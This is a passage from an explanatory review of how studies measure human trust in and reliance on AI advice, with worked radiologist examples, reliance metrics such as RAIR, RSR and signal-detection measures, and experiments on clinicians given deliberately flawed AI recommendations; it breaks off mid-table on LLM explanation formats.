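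Developers often add explanations to a system to try to raise trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, found a correlation of only 0.19 between explanations and trust. If explanations affected reliance only through trust, and if the TAIGHA figure of 0.35 held generally, the correlation between explanations and reliance would be about 0.19 × 0.35 ≈ 0.07. This calculation is rough and combines figures from different groups of people, but it shows how little a developer can infer about users' behaviour from a design change that raises their trust scores slightly.

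### What clinical studies measure

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, published between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 measured trust explicitly, and some of those used more than one method:

| How the study measured trust | Studies (of 57) |
|---|---|
| Self-report, such as rating scales | 41 |
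| Interviews, focus groups and similar methods | 19 |
| Behaviour, such as overriding the AI or changing a decision | 17 |
| Calibration, comparing trust or reliance with correct answers | 6 |

Of the 57 studies, only the six on calibration measured whether clinicians trusted the AI when they should. Twenty-eight reported a rise in trust, confidence or willingness to use AI, but Strong and colleagues warn against treating such a rise as evidence of well-calibrated reliance. They also found the measures too varied to establish how far, or in which direction, clinicians' stated trust differs from their behaviour.

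One cause is that different disciplines study performance and trust. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, observe that computer scientists concentrate on how well a system performs, while human factors researchers concentrate on how people perceive it. The two groups use separate frameworks, so their results are hard to compare for the same task. A hospital may have an accuracy figure from one study and a trust score from another, with different doctors and patients, and be unable to tell whether the trust matches the accuracy.

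Strong and colleagues recommend collecting trust ratings, behaviour and calibration together. The ratings could help explain the behaviour, for example by showing whether nurses who ignore a correct alert doubt it.

### Surveys of professionals

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers to an EASA survey from 231 aviation professionals who worked with AI or expected it to affect them. They read eight cases involving hypothetical AI systems and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each from 1 to 7. The overall average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. Trust had the lowest average of the three, at 4.28.

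An average of 4.4 could mean that nearly everyone chose 4 or 5, or that about half chose 7 and the rest chose 2, which would call for a very different response from a regulator. The average also combines answers to different questions. In the speech recognition case, the trust question was about whether the system would keep data about a person's performance private, and in the maintenance case it was about whether the system was sound enough to support decisions about an aircraft's airworthiness. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, these are different contracts. Berlenga also defines trust as "the belief that something is safe and reliable", which is perceived trustworthiness.

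About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight cases. Each person had eight chances to object, so this share could be high even if few people rejected any one case. If each person had an independent 13 percent chance of rejecting any given case, about two-thirds would still reject at least one (1 − 0.87^8 ≈ 0.67). The results for individual cases are more useful. People were least comfortable (3.62) with AI that took over an air traffic controller's role and caused the controller to lose the skills needed if the AI failed. They were most comfortable (5.17) with AI that assigned airlines to airport terminals.

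EASA recruited respondents through its own AI community and online channels, and three-quarters of them worked directly with AI. They may know more about AI, and like it more, than most pilots and engineers do. The survey closed in January 2024, so it is a poor guide to what the profession thinks of today's systems.

Trust also varied with the situation among hospital staff. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. The clinicians said whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient:

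| Patient | Clinicians who would trust the AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% | 63–85% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% | 35–60% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% | 32–57% |
| Not yet diagnosed, in the emergency department | 44% | 32–57% |

The drop between stable patients and the rest is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Clinicians may expect AI to make more mistakes with very sick patients, or they may expect the same number of mistakes but be less willing to risk them when a patient could die. That reluctance would be sensible even with an excellent tool. The survey didn't name a tool with a known error rate, so nobody can say whether 44 percent is too low, too high or about right.

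Anyone could answer the survey through a flyer or an email list, so there is no response rate. Of those who responded, 61 percent had never used AI in their clinical work. In interviews, five of the clinicians discussed a hypothetical patient with septic shock. They were sceptical about using AI for routine early steps, such as giving the first fluids, and more open to it for complicated later decisions, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. Five interviews are weak evidence, but they suggest that clinicians may consider whether they need help as well as how sick the patient is.

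Darla and colleagues propose testing a gradual introduction of AI that starts with less seriously ill patients, where trust is highest. Starting there makes sense because mistakes would usually do less harm. High trust is a weaker reason, because people may check a new tool less when they trust it.

### Patients of doctors who use AI

Patients usually have no contact with the AI their doctor uses, so they can judge only how the doctor uses it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany in which people imagined being patients at four eye appointments. In the first, with 489 participants, the doctor worked without AI, used AI that highlighted features in images of the eye, or used AI that also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

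On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with AI highlighting and 5.00 with an AI-suggested diagnosis, which was significantly lower than the other two. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice hardly differed, at 5.55, 5.62 and 5.42. A clinic that measured only trust would therefore conclude that diagnostic AI had put patients off, but it would see no clear effect if it measured only willingness.

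The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. When the doctor viewed it alongside the images, trust was 0.64 points lower for a suggested diagnosis than for highlighting. When the doctor formed an independent view first, the difference was only about 0.18 points and was not significant. Willingness to follow the advice was also lower when the AI suggested a diagnosis, so the split between trust and intention in the first experiment may not be reliable.

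The participants were about 25 years old on average and most were students, many of whom also had jobs. They only imagined being ill, and people with failing eyesight might answer differently. Schaffernak and colleagues also excluded people who misremembered how the doctor had used AI, though real patients may not notice such details. Including the excluded participants left the results for trust largely unchanged.

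RICS requires surveyors to tell clients in advance about their use of AI. If clients react as these participants did, the effect of telling them will depend on how the surveyor says she will use it. Clients may trust her no less if she says that AI will help her examine the photographs. They may become more wary if she says that AI will suggest the valuation, unless she adds that she will reach her own figure first.

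The participants' preference was reasonable. Many worried that a doctor who saw the AI's answer first would rely on it too much, and they wanted the doctor to form an independent view. But they knew the doctor had done so only from what they had read. A hospital could raise trust by the same amount either by requiring doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, or by printing a leaflet that says doctors do this. To find out which had happened, someone would have to compare the times when doctors entered their diagnoses and opened the AI's results.

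## How experiments measure reliance and whether it was appropriate

Most experiments on reliance measure how an AI changes people's decisions by comparing, for example, a doctor's diagnoses before and after she sees the AI's answers. Unlike a questionnaire, this comparison can show whether people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. But researchers score the results in several ways, and some common scores are highest for people who always follow the AI's advice.

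### First answer, advice, final answer

The standard set-up is the judge-advisor design, which researchers first used to study how people take advice from one another. Studies with an AI as the advisor became common around 2020, according to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Each case has three steps:

1. The participant (the judge) answers without help.
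2. The AI (the advisor) gives its answer.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which may repeat the first or replace it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain why it matters to record a person's answer before she sees the AI's advice. When her final answer matches the AI's, researchers need that first answer to tell whether the AI changed her mind or she already agreed with it.

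Suppose a radiologist judges whether each of 100 scans shows a fracture. An AI judges the same scans and gets 80 right. Working alone, the radiologist gets 70 right: 56 of the 80 the AI gets right and 14 of the 20 it gets wrong. She then sees the AI's answers and reconsiders her own.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Her final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | Right in all 56 |
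| Wrong | Right | 24 | Switches and is right in 18; stays wrong in 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | Stays right in 7; switches and is wrong in 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Wrong in all 6 |

On a yes-or-no task, she and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in 24 + 14 = 38 cases. She ends up with 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 correct answers, 11 more than she got alone and one more than the AI got.

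### How often people follow advice

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions.

The radiologist's final answer matches the AI's in 87 of 100 cases, so her agreement fraction is 87 percent. A hospital could calculate this from its records without knowing her first answers or the correct ones. But in 62 of those 87 cases, her answer already matched the AI's before she saw its advice.

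The switch fraction leaves out those 62 cases:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement.

She switched in 25 of 38 cases, a switch fraction of 66 percent. That fraction includes both the 18 switches that corrected a mistake and the seven that created one.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|.

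If a surveyor values a house at £300,000, sees an AI valuation of £340,000 and settles on £330,000, the weight of advice is 30,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.75. The weight would be the same whether the house was worth £340,000 or £290,000. Because the formula ignores direction, it would also be 0.75 if she had moved away from the advice, to £270,000. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) add that the measure is informative only for numerical answers. On a yes-or-no task, a person who disagrees with the AI can only switch to its answer or keep their own.

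The agreement fraction is the behavioural measure closest to what people usually mean by trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 study, people's scores on a scale of trust and belief in the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. The table below shows how misleading agreement can be as a measure of success. It compares the radiologist with four imaginary colleagues who give the same first answers but respond differently when they disagree with the AI.

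| Response to disagreement | Agreement with the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 80 |
| The radiologist | 87% | 81 |
| Follows the AI in 25 of the 38 cases, chosen at random | 87% | About 77 on average |
| Follows the AI only when it is right | 86% | 94 |
| Never follows the AI | 62% | 70 |

A manager who judged staff by how often they agree with the AI would rank the colleague who always follows it highest, although the radiologist gets one more case right and catches seven of the AI's 20 mistakes, while he catches none. A difference of one case in 100 could easily be luck, but the ideal colleague gets 94 cases right and still has a lower agreement fraction than the radiologist. Someone who chooses at random when to follow the AI could also have the same agreement fraction as the radiologist.

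### Whether they were right to follow it

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that use only the cases in which advice could have helped or harmed. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to correct advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person who starts out right resists wrong advice:

RAIR = correct switches ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice = 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75

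RSR = correct refusals ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice = 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5

Neither RAIR nor RSR means much alone, since the colleague who always follows the AI has a perfect RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and the one who never follows it has the reverse. Both measures also leave out the 62 cases of initial agreement because such cases "do not clearly signal reliance on the system" (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023).

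To decide whether reliance is appropriate overall, Schemmer and colleagues ask whether the person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. The radiologist passes, with 81 correct answers against 70 and 80. She beats the AI because she avoids seven of its mistakes and rejects only six of its correct answers:

RSR × 14 > (1 − RAIR) × 24, or 7 > 6.

Her success depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right in 95 cases out of 100, and her own accuracy, RAIR and RSR stayed the same, she would get about 90 right. She would be as good as before at judging disputed advice, but the hospital would do better by using the AI's answers unchanged. A professional body that sets targets for RAIR or RSR would therefore need to revise them as the tools improve.

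Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw the words that had most influenced it.

| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 30% | 39% |
| RSR | 72% | 69% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
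| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlighting raised RAIR, though only at the edge of statistical significance, and had no clear effect on RSR or trust. A researcher who measured only trust would have missed the increase in RAIR.

The people who saw only the verdict switched to right advice 30 percent of the time and to wrong advice 28 percent of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues interpret their RSR of 72 percent as skill at spotting bad advice, but it was high mainly because they rarely changed their minds.

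The study also found that people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they accepted more of both its good and bad advice. Both relationships were weak, but they support O'Neill's doubts about aiming for more trust.

### Three views of the same decision

Researchers don't agree on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures and found three views. Ten experiments took the traditional view and compared only the advice with the final answer. Another ten used RAIR and RSR. The remaining two took the dominance view, which Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) set out in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. This view concerns an AI's influence on human judgement, which can be harmful (automation bias) or helpful (algorithm appreciation).

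The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis list how each view labels all eight. Two of them show the disagreement best:

| What happened | Traditional view | RAIR and RSR | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person and the AI are both wrong, and the person stays wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
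| The person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |

In the six cases in the first row, the radiologist's first answer was wrong, the AI agreed with it, and she kept it. On the traditional view, she over-relied because she ended with the AI's wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out because she would have been wrong without the AI. That is reasonable for a researcher measuring the harm the advice did, but a hospital that employs her to check the AI needs to count them because they are AI mistakes she missed. The AI's agreement may also have discouraged her from looking again, and her first and final answers wouldn't show whether it did. Campagner and colleagues associate this pattern with complacency.

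In the second row, the person did well under each view, but her success counts as a kind of over-reliance under the dominance view. The label makes some sense if "over-reliance" means giving up one's own opinion for the AI's. Anyone who compared totals from different studies without checking the definitions could count the same 18 good decisions as successes in one study and failures in another.

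Even researchers who agree on which decisions are mistakes may divide by different totals. These are the radiologist's rates under three definitions:

| Mistakes as a share of | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 13 ÷ 20 = 65% | 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5% |
| Wrong advice when she was first right, or right advice when she was first wrong | 7 ÷ 14 = 50% | 6 ÷ 24 = 25% |
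| All initial disagreements | 7 ÷ 38 = 18% | 6 ÷ 38 = 16% |

The middle row is 1 − RSR and 1 − RAIR. The last row follows the formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, which inverts the fraction for the weight of advice. Over-reliance is almost nine times as common as under-reliance by the first definition, so a hospital might train the radiologist to be more sceptical, but the two are about equally common by the last. A report that "over-reliance fell to 18 percent" therefore means little unless readers know what the percentage is a share of.

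The dominance view has its own formulas. One subtracts harmful changes of mind from helpful ones and divides by all changes, which gives the radiologist (18 − 7) ÷ 25 = 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. Another measures automation bias by comparing the odds of being misled with the odds of rightly resisting:

automation bias = [7 ÷ (100 − 7)] ÷ [7 ÷ (100 − 7)] = 1.

A value of 1 means that wrong advice misled a person as often as they resisted it. Campagner and colleagues applied such measures to 330 clinicians and found that agreement with the AI reached 81 percent, but its effect on the quality of their decisions varied widely.

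### Following too often, or following in the wrong cases

RAIR and RSR score each decision by its outcome. But suppose an AI has been right on 95 of every 100 similar scans, and the doctor has no particular reason to doubt it on this one. Following it is sensible, even if it turns out to be wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) want a measure that doesn't count a decision as poor judgement just because it turned out badly.

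Guo and colleagues also point out a contradiction in earlier research. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow it more. Yet the same experiments often find that most of the lost performance comes from following wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

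Their method compares a person's result with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly. For the radiologist, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always keeping her own first answer. Here it is 80.
2. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the scans contain enough information to settle every disagreement, it is 94, because both are wrong in six cases.
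3. The most that combining the two could add is therefore 94 − 80 = 14 correct answers.
4. The radiologist followed the AI in 25 disagreements, one more than the ideal 24. Someone who followed it equally often but chose the cases perfectly would get 93.
5. Her reliance loss, the cost of following at the wrong rate, is (94 − 93) ÷ 14, or 7 percent.
6. Her discrimination loss, the cost of following in the wrong cases, is (93 − 81) ÷ 14, or 86 percent.

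The colleague who always follows the AI has a reliance loss of 100 percent and a discrimination loss of zero. The discrimination loss is zero because he never chooses which advice to follow, so it doesn't show that he can recognise bad advice. He needs to learn that the AI makes mistakes. The radiologist already follows the AI about as often as she should, so a general warning about over-reliance would not help her much. She needs help recognising which advice is wrong, such as a list of the kinds of fracture the AI tends to miss.

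The benchmark is the weak point of this calculation because researchers rarely know how much the available information could reveal. If nothing in the scans or the advice distinguished the AI's mistakes from its successes, the ideal decision-maker could do no better than always follow the AI, and the benchmark would fall from 94 to 80. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper and a lower limit.

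Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school entrance test with help from an AI of similar ability. The original researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they encouraged over-reliance. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI slightly too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

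In another experiment, people looked for fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering their opinions. The original study measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's recommendations. On such a task, people get better results when they accept more recommendations, so trust looks like a good measure of success. The same measure would fail with an AI that was no better than its users.

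Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, makes a similar separation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to cases in which the person first disagrees with the AI. The hit rate *H* is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. Then

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

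bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.75 becomes about 0.67. Sensitivity is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and rises as the person gets better at telling them apart. A negative bias means a general readiness to accept advice.

The radiologist accepts 75 percent of right advice and 50 percent of wrong advice, so her *d′* is about 0.67 and her *c* about −0.34. She has some ability to tell good advice from bad and leans towards accepting advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the average rates for participants who saw only the verdict give a *d′* of about 0.04, which confirms that their high RSR came mostly from a tendency to reject advice whether it was right or wrong.

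How readily someone should accept advice depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a threshold for acceptance that is too lenient for them, and gives a formula for the best threshold when people check AI-assisted work. Applied to advice, and simplified to costs alone, it means rejecting the AI's answer when

how much likelier the evidence is if the advice is wrong > (chance advice is right ÷ chance it is wrong) × (cost of rejecting right advice ÷ cost of accepting wrong advice).

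When the radiologist and the AI disagree, the AI is right 24 times and wrong 14 times. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice do equal harm, she should reject the AI's answer only when what she sees is at least 24 ÷ 14 ≈ 1.7 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. If accepting wrong advice does five times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.34, and she should often reject the AI's answer even when it is probably right. An acceptance rate that is appropriate for one task may therefore be too high for another.

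Separating the two also shows when a higher overall score doesn't mean people are judging advice better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overruled wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, anything that makes people more willing to accept it will raise the overall score.

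### How experiments differ from professional work

The judge-advisor design has people give their own answer before they see the AI's, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used such a sequence. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the task. Someone who has already worked through a case is better prepared to spot bad advice, but may also be reluctant to change their answer. The third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed tested the effect directly. People predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and some had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction. Those who answered first relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were no better at choosing when to rely on it. Over-reliance may be worse than these experiments suggest in workplaces where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

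*Beyond AI advice* describes how to avoid this problem by comparing people who get advice with a separate group who don't. Suppose 70 percent of unaided doctors diagnose a case correctly, and 85 percent do so after seeing the AI's correct answer. Without the advice, 30 percent would have been wrong. It changed the minds of 15 percent, so the acceptance rate is 15 ÷ 30 = 50 percent. Nobody has to answer before seeing the advice, but the method can't show which doctors changed their minds.

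Mistakes by the AI are also much more common in many experiments than in use. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' study was 86 percent accurate, but they chose the reviews so that it was wrong about half of those that participants saw. This was reasonable because RSR depends on cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. If an AI made mistakes in only 2 percent of cases and the radiologist was right about 70 percent of those, she would have to judge 1,000 scans to get 14 such cases. Even then, an RSR of 7 out of 14 would be compatible with a true rate from about 23 to 77 percent.

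But including so many AI mistakes can make always following the AI look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Participants were right only about 55 percent of the time on their own. Always following the AI would have made them right about 86 percent of the time on an ordinary selection of reviews, but in the experiment it gave them 50 percent and an RSR of zero. Frequent mistakes may also keep people more alert than they would be with a tool that makes one mistake in 50. The AI in the radiologist example is wrong in one case out of five, so the example's figures illustrate the formulas but don't show how a radiologist would perform with a good tool.

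All the measures of appropriate reliance require a known correct answer. A later scan may show whether a bone was broken, but two competent surveyors can value the same house differently, and there may never be a clear test of a lawyer's advice to settle a claim. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models make the problem worse. A lawyer may exchange 20 messages with a chatbot, accept two of its arguments, reject a third and rewrite the rest, so there is no single piece of advice to accept or refuse. The researchers suggest measuring how much of the AI's text survives in the final version, planting errors to see whether users find them, and recording whether users open the sources. Measuring surviving text has the same weakness as the agreement fraction, since a lawyer who checked every line and one who checked none might both keep 90 percent of a good draft. Planting errors comes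 closer to measuring RSR and doesn't require a first answer from the user.

A further limitation is that the experiments differ from professional work in their participants, tasks and stakes. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly recruited online. Seven experiments used a simulated AI. Some tasks, such as identifying birds or finding a way through a maze, had little to do with people's jobs. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 12 cents for each correct answer about a hotel review. A surveyor or doctor has years of training to draw on when the AI is wrong, and may lose a client, a patient or a licence over a mistake.

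## What happened when professionals were given AI advice

Researchers have tested how well doctors and nurses spot bad AI advice by giving them a mixture of right and wrong advice. Professional training helped in some experiments, but in most of them participants still followed a good deal of the wrong advice.

### Lower trust, but still accepted

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recorded trust and behaviour separately in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel each read 21 short fictional cases with a language model's diagnosis and recommendation for each case. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong.

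Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The average of the three ratings was their trust score. They learned only afterwards whether the recommendation was correct, and they won or lost ten points accordingly.

They accepted 83.5 percent of the correct recommendations and 50 percent of the wrong ones. Their trust scores were about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations, so on average they sensed a problem before anyone told them. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 for the fourth recommendation to 3.56 for the fifth, which was the first wrong one. Sixteen of the 34 people given that set still accepted the fifth recommendation.

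Participants accepted half of the bad advice, but a hospital that looked only at the ratings might conclude that its staff could recognise it. The averages don't prove that anyone knowingly accepted advice they distrusted, though. Choudhury and colleagues didn't test whether each person's choices matched their own ratings, so some participants may have distrusted a wrong recommendation and rejected it while others trusted and accepted it. Participants also didn't give their own answer first, so some may have accepted a wrong diagnosis that they would have made anyway.

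The study was a small pilot, and nobody checked the participants' licences. Most of them were nurses, who may not often make diagnoses alone. One group had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted its 50 missing decisions as rejections. Excluding the missing decisions changes the results little, with participants accepting 52 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejecting 13 percent of the correct ones.

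### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and co-authors, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors could choose whether to consult an AI, as they often can in ordinary practice. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and left the recommendations unchanged for the other half.

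Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5 percent of the time with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice. About 70 percent of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

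These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those three, the loss in the other three would be about 28 points. This is an estimate, because the published summary doesn't give separate scores for right and wrong advice. The errors could also have affected the cases with sound advice, for example if a doctor who caught one error then distrusted good advice in the next case.

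The trial is often relevant to arguments about training, which is usually a regulator's first response to over-reliance. It shows that 20 hours of instruction didn't fully prevent doctors from over-relying on AI advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done worse. Every participant also had access to AI advice, so the trial doesn't establish that flawed advice is worse than no advice.

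### How far experience protects

An older experiment on breast screening gives the clearest comparison between junior and senior staff. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

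| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only on those cases would have seen no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got over half of the mammograms wrong. The drop in accuracy between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column.

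In a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed the same 20 cases with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings normal without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal both times.

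Nine readers are too few to show that senior radiologists aren't misled by the AI's false alarms. Even if they aren't, they could still be misled when the AI misses an aneurysm. Misses are harder to catch because the AI marks no spot to examine, whereas an expert can look at the spot marked by a false alarm and recognise a harmless variation.

Experience did not protect doctors in another experiment, which tested whether they could learn from patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 doctors, with an average of 13 years of experience, 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive". The labels were meaningless, because 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. After deciding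 whether to treat each patient, the doctor saw whether the patient recovered.

The doctors treated 89 percent of the patients with the favourable label and 56 percent of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the favourable label and 51 for the other. Its true effectiveness on that scale was 50.

Doctors who followed the labels helped to produce evidence that seemed to confirm them. Of 30 patients with the favourable label, an average doctor treated about 27, and around 19 of the 30 would have recovered. Of the other 30, the doctor treated about 17, and around 14 of the 30 would have recovered. Anyone who only counted recoveries would think the AI had picked out the right patients. A doctor could discover the error only by comparing treated patients across the two groups, or by giving both groups the drug equally often.

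Another 118 doctors did the same task with a drug that had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The doctors gave the drug to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the rest. Although the correct effectiveness rating was zero for both groups, they rated the drug at 67.6 for the first and 47.2 for the second.

Vinas and colleagues had previously found the same pattern among members of the public. The doctors' task was artificial, with no medical history or test results, so they couldn't use much of their expertise. The study also had no group that received the same labels from a human specialist, and doctors might have followed those just as closely. But the doctors received feedback on every patient, which is supposed to correct misplaced trust.

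No lawyers or auditors took part in these experiments. The results seem most likely to carry over to work that resembles reading a mammogram, where the professional must weigh ambiguous evidence and can't quickly look up the answer. An auditor does this kind of work when judging an AI estimate of how much a company's customers will fail to pay. The results seem less likely to apply to a lawyer checking whether a case exists, because the lawyer can quickly look it up.

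### What the doctors' ratings showed

In the first of Vinas and colleagues' experiments, doctors rated the reliability of the AI's labels after treating their 60 patients. The labels contained no information, but the doctors gave them an average of 3.65 out of 5. Vinas and colleagues expected doctors who thought the AI more reliable to follow the labels more closely, but found no significant relationship. General attitudes to AI didn't predict how closely doctors followed the labels either. Surveying these doctors about their trust in AI would therefore have been a poor way to identify who was relying on it too much.

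The 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues erred in the other direction. Choudhury and colleagues report that the dermatologists followed correct advice more often than wrong advice but mostly kept to their own opinions. They were assessing images in their own speciality, while most of Choudhury and colleagues' participants were nurses judging short written cases.

Trust can also affect a professional's confidence without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents explained why they had revised their first reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. Those who changed the rating gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first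 judgement. The measures of reliance that compare first and final answers would miss these cases, even though a more certain doctor may be less likely to order another test.

### Explanations

Many developers offer explanations as the remedy for over-reliance, expecting that a doctor who can read the AI's reasoning will notice when it is bad. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of AI advice in a study of 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, with its own mistakes left in, as a plain answer, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of how it reached its answer.

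Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from the plain answer (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors to find and correct the AI's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI support a narrower conclusion:

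| Format | AI's first answer correct | Matched a right diagnosis (sound / faulty explanation) | Matched a wrong diagnosis (sound / faulty explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 90% / 81% | 25% / 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 88% / 75% | 63% / 80% |
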